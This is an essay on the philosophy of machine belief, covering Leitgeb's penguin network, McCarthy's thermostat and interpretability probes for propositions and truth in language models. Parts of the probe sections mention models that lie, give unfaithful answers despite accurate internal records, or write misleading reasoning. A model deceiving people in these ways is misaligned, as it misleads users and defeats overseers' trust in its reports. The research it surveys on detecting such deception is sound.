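"The best sense" doesn't mean "the most true beliefs". The penguin network could instead be labelled so that *b* is "7 is prime", *f* is "2 is even", *w* is "5 is odd" and *p* is "9 is prime". The first three are true and the last is false. *n*₄ rules out this combination when it is on, so all the network's beliefs are true as long as *n*₄ is off. In a zoo that has ostriches but no penguins, the network would never be wrong about arithmetic, whereas on the ordinary reading it would be wrong about every ostrich.

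Lewis can reject the arithmetical reading because he wants the beliefs to be reasonable. When a penguin arrives, *n*₄ turns on, and on this reading the network comes to believe that 9 is prime, although a penguin is no evidence for that. However, expecting an ostrich to fly is reasonable if most birds one has met could fly. This account can also explain false beliefs, since a reasonable subject with limited evidence will have some.

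We could even read *b* as "a bird, if it is before 2100, and otherwise a fish" instead of "bird", and this would fit everything the network has done so far equally well. Lewis later suggested that some properties are more natural than others and that interpretations should favour the natural ones. Chalmers considered a similar defence against Putnam, who had grouped the rock's states in a very artificial way. He decided not to rely on it because he doubted that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would rule out such groupings.

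Even if we accept natural properties, the penguin network gives an interpreter very little evidence for choosing labels. Its detectors can support the label "bird" over "fish", but "can fly" and "perches in trees" are equally natural, and both are true of most birds and false of penguins. Without a flight detector, either would work as a label for *f*. If the network controlled a camera that tilted upwards whenever *n*₂ became active, there would be some reason to choose "can fly".

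## The thermostat and the penguin network: what belief needs besides an active pattern

Suppose that something has settled what each pattern in the penguin network is about, and that {*n*₁, *n*₂} is the pattern for "it can fly". By Leitgeb's definition, whenever both units are on, the network believes that the thing in front of it can fly. But content alone doesn't make a belief, since a newspaper page can have the content that it will rain tomorrow without believing anything.

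### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy thought that belief requires very little. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he considered a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. The thermostat doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold" to believe that the room is too cold, because the internal structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language, not the thermostat's.

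McCarthy writes such an ascription as *B*(*s*, *p*), meaning that the machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*. Leitgeb's definition has this form, with *B*(*s*, φ) true when *I*(φ) ⊆ *s*. McCarthy doubted that one formula could define belief for all machines, so he proposed criteria for judging whether a given *B* is a good one for a given machine. "Good" means that the machine has the beliefs we would expect it to have, whether or not they are true. These are the main criteria, applied to both systems:

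| Criterion | Thermostat | Penguin network |
|---|---|---|
| It believes the obvious consequences of its beliefs | does no reasoning | believes all consequences, obvious or not |
| New beliefs come from observation or follow plausibly from old ones | observation only | both |
| Its beliefs are consistent | yes | usually, once it has settled |
| It does what it believes will achieve its goals | yes | has no goals or actions |
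| It believes what it asserts, unless it aims to lie | sends only commands | sends nothing |
| It has no more beliefs than we need to explain its states and behaviour | one of three at a time | 32,768 after "bird" |

The network does better than the thermostat at reasoning and worse at everything that involves action. It also has far more beliefs than McCarthy would want to ascribe to it, since he prefers short lists. Once it has settled after receiving the input "bird", it believes half of the 65,536 formulas that differ in meaning, although a list of four (it is a bird, can fly, has wings and isn't a penguin) would explain the same changes of state. The preference for short lists also means that stones have no beliefs, because they don't do anything that beliefs would help explain.

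McCarthy admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but they can help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house was too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat falsely believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat falsely believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken, and the fault was a stuck valve. If someone cut the wires from a thermostat to the furnace, McCarthy would still want to say that the thermostat knew the room was too cold, because that might help someone fix the problem.

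Searle ridiculed McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, he calls it his favourite exaggerated claim about computers and says he admires McCarthy's courage. The standard objection behind the joke is that any theory that gives thermostats beliefs must be wrong, because we are surer that they have none than we are of any theory of belief.

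McCarthy refused to answer objections of the form "it has no mental qualities unless it also does X". In a later draft, McCarthy (1983) explains that if we define a mind by most human qualities, we will conclude that present machines have no minds and lose the help of everyday psychology in understanding them. He preferred to ask about one mental quality at a time.

This shows that ascribing beliefs to machines can be useful, which is weaker than showing they have any. McCarthy also sets a stricter standard: an ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it does about a person. If a person believes the room is too cold, we can expect them to look for a jumper, agree when someone else complains of the cold, and worry about the orchids on the windowsill. If a thermostat believes it, we can expect only a signal to the furnace. By this standard the thermostat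 is a borderline case at best. We can apply the same standard to the penguin network by asking how much of what we normally learn from "she believes that it can fly" is also true of a network with an active pattern.

### Believing, supposing and wanting

When we learn that a person believes something, we normally learn that they take it to be true, and don't just imagine it or wish for it. Even a thermostat can have the same content in two ways. Suppose its thermometer and dial both stand at 20 degrees. Each has the content that the room is at 20 degrees, but the reading is like a belief and the setting is like a goal because of how the parts work together. When the room cools, the reading changes but the setting doesn't, and the furnace heats the room until it matches the setting again. Chalmers accordingly says that a thermostat plausibly has both representations and goals.

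Leitgeb's networks have a single mapping, for beliefs, and nothing that corresponds to the thermostat's dial. One could add a second mapping for goals, but the formal conditions would do little to show which mapping was which. The conditions do fit some attitudes poorly. For example, the entailment condition is implausible for wanting, because a patient who wants to recover from an illness doesn't want to have been ill, even though recovering entails it. But the conditions fit supposing just as well as believing. If I suppose that something is a bird and can fly, I suppose that it can fly.

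We can see the problem by adding two units, *c* and *h*, to the penguin network. *n*₂ excites *c*, which tilts a camera upwards, and *h* blocks the connection from *n*₂ to *c* when it is on. Both units are auxiliary, so they belong to no formula's pattern. If the input is "bird" and *h* is off, the network concludes that the thing can fly, and the camera tilts. If *h* is on, the network draws the same conclusions about the bird but the camera stays still, much as a person can reason from an assumption without acting on it. The pattern for "it can fly" is active in both cases, so by Leitgeb's definition the network has the same belief.

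Requiring *h* to be off would repair the definition only if we already knew that *h* marks suppositions. A unit that stopped the camera from tilting when the camera's motor overheated would have the same connection, and an overheated motor is no reason to deny that the network believes the bird can fly.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* proposes to sort states by what they do. We list the characteristic functions of belief, desire and intention, and a state that has the functions on exactly one list counts as the corresponding attitude. The method is sensible, but it can't separate beliefs from suppositions in Leitgeb's original network, because that network has no outputs.

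### Belief and action

Many philosophers define belief and desire together, by what they lead someone to do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives Robert Stalnaker's 1984 version. To desire something is to be inclined to act in ways that would help bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe that *p* is to be inclined to act in ways that would help satisfy one's desires if *p* and one's other beliefs were true.

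The thermostat fits this definition quite well, because turning on the heat would tend to make the room OK if the room were too cold. The definition gives no sensible result for the penguin network, which has no actions or desires. If believing requires at least one disposition to act, the network believes nothing. If it only requires that any actions the network is disposed to take would satisfy its desires, the network believes everything, including that the bird is a fish.

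With the camera attached, the network does something, but an upward tilt has two possible explanations. The system might believe the bird can fly and want to keep it in view, or believe the bird can't fly and want to look elsewhere. Chalmers notes that theories based on how a system uses a state often leave this kind of question open, and that philosophers increasingly combine them with theories based on the information the state carries. We have assumed that the content of the patterns is settled, which favours the first explanation. The active pattern then arguably counts as a belief, although the accompanying desire is little more than one connection to a motor.

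A belief need not affect what someone actually does, since a paralysed person still has beliefs. The thermostat with cut wires is similar, because it would act if someone reconnected them. Leitgeb's network is different because it never had an output to disconnect.

### States cut off from general inference

Some states carry information and affect what people do, yet hardly anyone would call them beliefs. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls them subdoxastic and gives three examples:

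- Speakers can tell whether a new sentence is grammatical without being able to say how they know. They presumably have states that store information about the grammar of their language.
- In experiments by Julesz, each eye sees a copy of the same random pattern of black and white dots. If one section of one copy is shifted sideways, that section appears to stand in front of the rest or behind it. Something in the viewer's visual system must measure the shift, but the viewer is only aware of which dots look nearer.
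- Hess showed men two photographs that were identical except that he had enlarged the woman's pupils in one of them. The men found her more attractive in that one and couldn't say why.

Stich thinks these states differ from beliefs in two ways. People can normally report their beliefs and become conscious of them. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes a rule of grammar, and also believes that if the rule is correct, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Someone who merely has the rule stored, as every speaker of the language may, won't draw this conclusion even if they believe the same thing about what the rule would imply.

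Gilbert Harman had argued that such states are beliefs. He held that the visual system infers distances from cues such as overlapping surfaces, and that inference starts from beliefs, so even the stimulation of the retina must count as a belief. Stich agrees that the visual system probably draws inferences, but denies that only beliefs can take part in them.

Leitgeb's theorems show that the network's transitions obey the rules of nonmonotonic inference. Concluding from this that the network has beliefs requires Harman's premise. If Stich is right to reject that premise, a network could obey the rules perfectly without believing anything.

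By one measure, the network's factual beliefs are very well integrated. If it receives "it has wings" and "if it has wings, it is a penguin" together, it immediately believes that the thing is a penguin, because the patterns {*n*₁, *n*₃} and {*n*₄} together include {*n*₁, *n*₄}. But the rules for the mapping guarantee this, and the premises can concern only four features of one object.

Isolation also depends on what surrounds the network, because on its own the network has no other beliefs to be cut off from. If it were part of someone's visual system and only made the eyes turn upwards, its states would be as cut off from that person's beliefs as the measurement of the shifted dots is.

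The case for ascribing normic beliefs to the network is much weaker. The network uses "normal birds can fly" whenever it goes from "bird" to "it can fly", but Leitgeb's mapping assigns patterns only to formulas built with "not", "and" and "or", so the normic conditional has no pattern and can't serve as a premise. A person who believes that birds normally fly can infer that an aviary needs a roof. The network is more like a speaker who follows a rule of grammar without being able to reason about it. McCarthy similarly distinguishes believing the laws of logic from merely using them, which is what many problem-solving programs of the 1970s did.

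It is less clear how much integration matters. A later essay also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* considers someone who has conscious access to a rule of grammar and believes that if the rule is correct, Chomsky is mistaken, but isn't disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If this person does believe the rule and just reasons badly, then conscious access matters more than integration, and good inferences won't be enough to give a network beliefs. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that even the states people put into words meet standards like integration imperfectly, and that non-verbal states meet them better than one might think. This makes integration a matter of degree, and the penguin network has a little of it.

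### One object and simple predicates

McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs to thermostats, but he was stricter about neural networks. *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (McCarthy, 1987), a commentary on Smolensky's work, objects that the networks he had seen only applied simple predicates to one fixed object. For example, the room network of Rumelhart and colleagues couldn't learn that a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, because none of its inputs relates one room to another. Learning this might require an entirely different network that reuses nothing from the old one.

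McCarthy calls the missing quality elaboration tolerance, the ability of a representation to take in additional phenomena. His other example is NETtalk, a network that reads English aloud and needed considerable training to adjust its 20,000 weights. An English speaker who is told that Q stands for "ch" and X for "sh" in Chinese names can use this immediately. McCarthy thinks they clearly don't do this by instantly adjusting thousands of synapses.

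The complaint about predicates applies fully to the penguin network. Its four simple sentences are all about the thing in front of it, so it can't believe that one bird is larger than another, or that this penguin is the one it saw before.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts have recombinable parts, so anyone who can think that Abel hit Cain can also think that Cain hit Abel. They called this feature of thought systematicity. A network with one unit for each thought wouldn't explain it, because such a network could have either thought without the other. Giving the network's thoughts recombinable parts would explain systematicity, but Fodor and Pylyshyn said that the network would then merely be a way of building a symbolic system out of units.

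The penguin network isn't systematic even with its own few predicates. It can consistently believe that something is a bird and can't fly, but not that something can fly and isn't a bird.

Smolensky replied with a way of combining vectors that keeps track of roles. Each person and each role has its own list of activity levels, for example:

- Abel (1, 1) and Cain (1, −1)
- the one who hits (1, 1) and the one who is hit (1, −1)

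To put a person in a role, one multiplies each number for the person by each number for the role. Abel as the one who hits gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and Cain as the one who is hit gives (1, −1, −1, 1). The sum, (2, 0, 0, 2), stands for "Abel hits Cain". Swapping the roles gives (2, 0, 0, −2), so the two thoughts have different patterns. One can also calculate from a pattern who does the hitting. Adding the two numbers in each half of (2, 0, 0, 2) gives (2, 2), which is Abel's vector doubled. The same calculation for (2, 0, 0, −2) gives (2, −2), which is Cain's vector doubled.

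Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the parts are not really there. The pattern for Abel as the one who hits was (1, 1, 1, 1), but two of the four units in the whole pattern, (2, 0, 0, 2), are inactive. A written sentence can't be on the page without its words, but here the whole can be present without its parts. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that the parts then can't cause anything.

Whether or not that defeats Smolensky, it is a problem for any definition that ascribes beliefs by checking which units are on. Leitgeb's union rule and Gärdenfors's conjunctions both combine the patterns for Abel, Cain and hitting in the same way whether Cain hits Abel or Abel hits Cain. Smolensky's method distinguishes the two cases, but the parts then have to be calculated from the pattern, and we have to specify how complicated that calculation can be before it supplies the content itself.

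Belief may not require this much structure. Chalmers is willing to count the map-like representations of mice and bees as propositional attitudes in a generalized sense, though they are not built like sentences. Anyone who thinks that mice have beliefs shouldn't demand sentences from a network. But even a mouse's map represents how several places are related, which is more than the penguin network can do.

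### What theories of belief imply for the network

Leitgeb's definition is closest to representationalism, on which a belief is an inner state with content. In Fodor's version, to believe something is to have a sentence in a language of thought that plays the role of a belief. Philosophers often picture this as a sentence in a "belief box", with other boxes for desires and suppositions. The penguin network meets neither of Fodor's conditions, because its patterns lack the structure of sentences and it has only one box, which nothing marks as the one for beliefs.

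According to dispositionalists, to believe something is to have certain tendencies, or dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* distinguishes dispositions to behave, to enter other mental states and to have conscious experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel's theory includes all three, and it allows that someone with only some of the dispositions typical of a belief may be in between believing and not believing. The penguin network's tendency to go from one pattern to another is at most a small part of what we expect from a believer, so the network probably doesn't count even as an in-between case.

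Interpretationists ask whether it makes sense to treat something as a believer. For Dennett, this is a pragmatic question about how well ascribing beliefs predicts behaviour. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) explains that one can answer it without asking whether the system "really" has beliefs. The penguin network has no behaviour unless we count the activity of its units, which the update rule predicts perfectly. For a network with thousands of units and unknown wiring, however, ascribing beliefs might be the only practical way to predict where it will settle. Donald Davidson held the stricter view that only creatures with a language have beliefs, which excludes the penguin network however large it grows.

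*AI Wellbeing* orders these theories by how much they require of a believer's internal structure, with dispositionalism near the bottom and representationalism at the top. It finds that almost all of them suggest that language agents, AI systems that use a language model to choose their actions, can have beliefs and desires. Unlike a simple machine such as the thermostat, the penguin network has inner states with content but lacks the behaviour that even the least demanding theories require. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat internal representations and dispositions to act as two separate aspects of having a mind, and Leitgeb's definition covers only internal representations.

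### A component of an agent

In his first paper on these networks, *Nonmonotonic reasoning by inhibition nets*, Leitgeb writes that they "may be regarded as cognitive agents". That is hard to defend, because the networks have no goals and take no actions. It is much more plausible that a network models one component of an agent, the part that updates its beliefs. Decision theorists similarly represent an agent's probabilities separately from its preferences, without treating the probabilities alone as an agent.

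On this reading, an agent believes φ when the pattern for φ is active in the component that plays the role of belief. This answers the objections about attitude and action, because the rest of the agent supplies both the attitude and the link to action. If the agent used an identical network to work out what follows from an assumption, that network's active patterns would be suppositions. Integration would depend on how the component was connected to the rest of the agent. The objection about structure remains, because four simple sentences about one object cannot express a relation between two birds, whatever the network is connected to.

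McCarthy gives a general defence of such definitions. He thinks some concepts have meaning only within an approximate theory, and can't be more precise than the theory allows. In his example, one ski instructor says a pupil wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees, and another says he fell because he didn't put his weight on his downhill ski. They can settle the disagreement by watching a film because they share a theory of skiing in which the knees can change while everything else stays the same. "Belief" could have a definite meaning in the same way, within a theory that divides an agent into perception, beliefs, goals and actions.

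The definition then no longer tells us what makes a component the one for beliefs, which is a large part of what philosophers want to know. McCarthy can say that the thermostat with cut wires still has its knowledge because he regards it as a broken control system and not just as a collection of parts. The penguin network, by contrast, is a component that nobody has yet put into an agent.

### Quasi-beliefs

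A different approach is to avoid the word "belief". Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we can understand language models as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes that *p* if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes *p*. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Chalmers's explanation that interpretationists define belief in exactly this way, whereas he is only defining a new term. Chalmers says most philosophers don't think that such an interpretation is enough for real belief. He also calls quasi-beliefs "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the apartment it cleans.

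The term "quasi-belief" fits McCarthy's thermostat well. McCarthy and Searle could agree that the thermostat quasi-believes the room is too cold and still disagree about whether it believes this. The term suits the penguin network less well, because quasi-beliefs depend on behaviour and the network has none until someone connects a camera. Chalmers's broader category of generalized propositional attitudes fits the network better. It covers any system's models and goals, whether or not the system has a mind, and one can ascribe these attitudes on the basis of internal mechanisms as well as behaviour.

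Congdon objects that quasi-beliefs are too easy to ascribe to be informative, since even ELIZA, a very basic early chatbot, would have quasi-desires. He thinks we will eventually have to find out whether a language model's quasi-beliefs are actual beliefs. He also points out that quasi-beliefs can change completely when a user tells the model to act as a villain, and doubts that a state one prompt can reverse is psychological at all. But a human actor playing a villain also says things they don't believe, and keeps their own beliefs throughout. So Congdon's example may be another case where it is unclear whether a system believes something or only pretends to. Adding "quasi-" doesn't help, because we would still have to distinguish quasi-believing from quasi-pretending.

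## Language models: reading propositions and truth values off activations

Leitgeb decided what the activation patterns in the penguin network mean. A language model has thousands of units in every layer, and its developers assigned no meaning to any of them, so anyone who wants to ascribe beliefs to the model has to find the mapping from propositions to activation patterns by experiment.

### From patterns to directions

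Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The model represents each token as a list of activity levels, called the token's residual stream, and revises this list layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small feedforward network then processes each token separately. In Tulu-2-13b, a fairly small model from 2023 discussed below, the list has 5,120 entries and passes through 40 layers. We can treat each entry as a unit whose activity can take any value, including negative ones.

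When activity is graded, asking whether every unit in a pattern is on no longer makes much sense. Most researchers replace the pattern with a direction in activation space, the space in which each possible list of activity levels is a point. A direction gives each unit a weight. Researchers multiply each unit's activity by its weight, add up the results and check whether the total reaches a threshold.

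Leitgeb's test is a special case of this. In the penguin network, the pattern for "it can fly" is {*n*₁, *n*₂}. If those two units each have a weight of 1, the others have a weight of 0 and the threshold is 2, the weighted sum reaches the threshold exactly when both units are on.

His rule for "and" doesn't carry over, though. Suppose two contents each have a direction with a threshold of 1, and their current totals are 3 and 0, so only the first counts as present. The nearest equivalent of taking the union is to add the directions and add the thresholds. This gives a total of 3 against a threshold of 2, so the conjunction counts as present although one of its parts doesn't. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a model that believes two things also believes their conjunction.

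Researchers find directions by training probes. They run the model on many inputs, record its activity, label each input by, for example, whether it mentions France, and fit the probe's weights to best predict the labels from the activity. The simplest method subtracts the average activity for inputs that don't mention France from the average for inputs that do.

A probe can succeed for the wrong reasons, so researchers test it on inputs it wasn't trained on. They also shuffle the labels and retrain it, because a probe that can learn arbitrary labels is weak evidence about the model. Most use linear probes, since a flexible enough mapping can find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

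The most important control is to intervene on the activity. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a powerful enough probe might itself compute the board from a list of moves stored in the activity. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activity so that the probe would read a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the edited board, which is good evidence that the model itself uses the information.

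### Propositional probes

An Othello probe classifies a fixed set of squares. Decoding what a model takes from ordinary text is harder because the number of possible propositions is enormous. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, build propositions out of their parts. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", their method should recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

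The experiments used Tulu-2-13b and passages about two named people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food, so each passage contains six propositions. The probes were trained only on simple template sentences, then tested on short stories with the same content and on Spanish translations of those stories.

The first step uses four probes, for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each has a direction for every value in its domain, such as one for Peru and one for Italy. At each token, each probe returns the value with the highest total, or nothing if every total is below a threshold.

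This leaves the binding problem, which arose earlier when the red and large detectors responded to a small red ball and a large blue box. Finding Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist in the activity doesn't settle who has which job. Feng and Steinhardt had already found that the activity for a name is roughly the sum of two vectors. One depends on the name itself, and the other, the binding vector, depends on the name's place in the passage. The name's attribute has a matching binding vector. Swapping the binding vectors of two names makes the model swap its answers about them.

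To find the directions that binding vectors use, Feng and colleagues start with a passage containing two pairs, such as Alice with Laos and Bob with Peru.

1. They move the two names' binding vectors to the midpoint between them, and do the same for the countries. The model can no longer tell who lives where, so the probability of a correct answer falls to about 0.5.
2. They add a small change *x* to one name and subtract it from the other. They do the same with a change *y* for the countries.
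3. They measure *F*(*x*, *y*), the average probability that the model now gives to the correct answers.

*F* rises above 0.5 if *x* and *y* match in the way binding vectors do. The matrix of second derivatives of *F* with respect to *x* and *y* shows which combinations have this effect. Its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, are enough to swap the bindings, even in passages with a third pair that was not used to find these directions.

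Finally, for each country, occupation and food that the probes detect, the method chooses the name whose activity is most similar along these 50 directions and outputs the resulting proposition.

Feng and colleagues compare this with asking the model directly, using questions such as "What is the occupation of John?". Their main score is the number of propositions that are both decoded and correct, divided by the number that are decoded, correct, or both. If a method gets four propositions right and swaps the two people's foods, it scores 4/8, or 0.5.

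| Passages | Score from asking the model | Score from the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, with "Always answer the opposite" in front | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, with the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, with the same instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

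When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 binding directions with random ones, the score on templates fell to 0.33. Assigning all six attributes to one person gives the same score, because three propositions are then right and three are wrong, which gives 3/9. Nearly all the information about which attributes belong to which person therefore comes from the binding directions.

The scores look less impressive when all six propositions must be right, which happened for 97% of the templates but only 55% of the stories and 26% of the Spanish stories. The food probe was the weakest in Spanish. The similarity measure was also poor at distinguishing the second person from the third in passages with three people.

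### Belief or a record of the text

Feng and colleagues describe the decoded propositions as the model's beliefs about the passage. They argue that models often represent a passage accurately and then answer unfaithfully. The intervention experiments support part of this. Changing the binding changes the answers, so the model evidently uses these states.

A model told to answer the opposite needs the right answer in order to give its opposite, so it is not so surprising that the states survive this instruction. The score of 0.00 after training to answer wrongly has a similar explanation. A model that guessed between the two occupations in a passage would be right about half the time, so a model that is never right must have some way of avoiding the correct answer.

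The internal record isn't always accurate either. In another experiment, passages stated the genders of people in stereotypically male or female occupations. The model's answers and, to a lesser extent, the binding directions were biased towards the stereotype. Some of the bias therefore seems to affect how the model represents the passage, before it answers any question.

The lookup step gives a stronger reason for doubt. The method infers the relation from the kind of attribute, so it always treats a country it detects as the place where one of the named people lives. If a passage contained "Greg has never lived in Peru" and the probes detected Greg and Peru, the method could only output LivesIn(Greg, Peru) or attach Peru to somebody else. It would have the same problem with "Anna wrongly thinks that Greg lives in Peru". The model may well represent how these sentences differ from "Greg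 lives in Peru", but the probes aren't designed to detect that difference.

The decoded propositions thus record which person has which attribute in the text. To count them as beliefs, we would also need to know that the model accepts the text as true. Someone reading a novel can answer questions about Greg the nurse without believing that he exists. Leitgeb's network had the same ambiguity between believing and supposing.

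Even as a record, the method can represent only some kinds of proposition. It can tell a person from a country because they are in different domains. But in "Abel hits Cain" both are people, so we can't tell who hit whom just from knowing that they are bound together. Feng and colleagues suggest that future probes could also represent roles, as Smolensky's vectors do.

### Thought logging

Chalmers treats these probes as an early step in a larger programme, propositional interpretability, which aims to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions. One concrete goal he sets for it is thought logging, which means building a system that records an AI system's propositional attitudes over time. For a chess program, an entry might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

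Reading propositions and truth values off a language model's activations resembles Lewis's problem of radical interpretation, except that the interpreter starts from the model's computations. Lewis admitted that nobody could carry out his project on a person, because nobody has all the physical facts. But researchers can record every weight and activation in an artificial network.

A complete log would be endless, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgements, or only those that match a query.

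Ordinary probes also find only what researchers have trained them to look for. One alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The largest one Anthropic trained on its Claude 3 Sonnet model had 34 million entries, of which only about 100 were nonzero at a time. One entry was active for mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

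However, just under half of the entries seem to be interpretable. Many of these may stand for concepts, but a list of active concepts isn't a proposition. As Chalmers points out, "kill" and "humans" may both be active whether the system is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". He suggests combining sparse autoencoders with binding probes. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a more recent method, which trains another language model to take activations as input and answer any question about them. This removes the need for a fixed list of questions, but some of the content of the answers may come from the second model rather than the activations.

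The attitudes are harder still to identify, because a probe learns from examples labelled true or false, and a system's goals have no equally obvious labels. There is some indirect evidence of plans. Goldstein and Levinstein report that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming poem, features for possible rhyme words become active before it writes the line that ends with one of them.

Many models now write out their reasoning in sentences before they answer, and this reasoning can include goals. But Chalmers notes that it is often inaccurate about why a model gave its answer and may leave out important steps. One would still have to look inside the model to know when to trust the written reasoning.

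### Truth probes and negated sentences

The researcher supplies the sentence, so a truth probe doesn't have to identify which proposition the model is representing. The model is given "Paris is the capital of France", for example, and the probe is meant to detect from the activations whether the model treats the sentence as true. The set-up resembles Ramsey, Stich and Garon's Network A, except that the truth judgment has to be found in the model's internal activations instead of read from a labelled output unit.

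*Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*, by Levinstein and Herrmann, explains that asking a model whether it believes a sentence isn't enough to find out, because models sometimes make things up or lie, including about their own beliefs. A reliable truth probe would let researchers compare what a model believes with what it tells people.

Azaria and Mitchell published an early attempt in 2023. They trained probes on the activity that true and false sentences produced, and reached high accuracy on their own datasets. A year earlier, Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels. It uses pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives the two statements the probabilities *p* and *q*, the training minimises

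(*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The first part requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from giving both statements 0.5. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. But 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the method by itself can't determine which of the two statements the model takes to be true.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both kinds of probe. They noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's datasets contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". They later wrote in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) that adding negated sentences to a dataset of common facts had reduced accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would give about 50%. Training the probes on some other negated sentences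 didn't solve the problem. Burns and colleagues' method was also fragile.

An invented example with two units shows how a probe can do well on one kind of sentence and badly on another. Unit 1 tracks whether the sentence is true, and unit 2 tracks whether the named city is in the named country.

| Sentence | True? | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | yes | 1 | 2 |
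| Rome is the capital of France | no | −1 | −2 |
| Rome is not the capital of France | yes | 1 | −2 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | no | −1 | 2 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on only the first two sentences by subtracting one average from the other. The probe's direction is (2, 4), and it classifies those two sentences correctly. The third sentence's total is 2 − 8 = −6, so the probe classifies it as false, and the fourth's is −2 + 8 = 6, so it classifies that one as true. Both are wrong, so accuracy over all four is 50%. Training on all four sentences gives the direction (2, 0), which classifies them all correctly.

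Here the network distinguishes truth from falsehood, but the first probe found the wrong direction. A probe that does poorly on negated sentences therefore isn't measuring belief, though the model may still have beliefs that another probe could find.

Later probes have done better. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bürger and colleagues (2024) classified unambiguous truths and lies with 94% accuracy from layer 12 activations in Llama-3-8B. That layer is well before the output, so the model seems to compute whether a statement is true fairly early in its processing.

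*How Well Do Truth Probes Generalise?* includes a comment from a researcher who compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that truth probes generalised better in the larger ones. The suggested explanation is that small models mostly represent surface features of a sentence, while larger ones develop more abstract categories. Some early failures may therefore be due to the models as well as the probes.

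A probe also depends on what its trainers count as untrue, since some statements are neither true nor false. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) measure this dependence in sixteen open models by changing the labels of such statements and seeing how far the boundary between "true" and "not true" shifts. If it shifted far, the probe would reflect the researchers' definition of truth as much as any distinction in the model.

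### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein concluded from these failures that researchers had been probing for the wrong thing. They proposed four conditions that a state should meet before we treat it as a belief. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy.** The probe's verdicts should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, which can be tested with settled facts. This matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs so well. Reasonable beliefs are much harder to check for than true ones, though requiring them instead might be fairer to a model trained on misleading texts. Accuracy isn't sufficient, because a probe that detects a property such as "true and easy to check online" would give the same verdicts on settled facts as one that detects truth.

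**Coherence.** The verdicts should be consistent with one another, and the same method should work for logical combinations of sentences. For instance, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict. One can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model shouldn't believe both that it does and that it doesn't. Coherence isn't sufficient either, since the sentences true in some imaginary world are also coherent.

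**Uniformity** means that the same probe should work across subjects, so one might train it on cities and test it on plants. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that the direction for truth could differ even between positive and negated sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic condition. A model that stored truth differently for every subject might still track truth, but we couldn't use what we learned about one subject to find out what the model believes about another.

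The **use** condition is that the model should use the state as one uses a belief. To test this, researchers change the state and see whether the output changes accordingly. For example, if a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain, pushing its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood might make it recommend a newspaper instead. This is the hardest condition to test, since the effect of a belief depends on the system's goal. A truthful model and a deceptive one might rely on the same true belief but give opposite answers.

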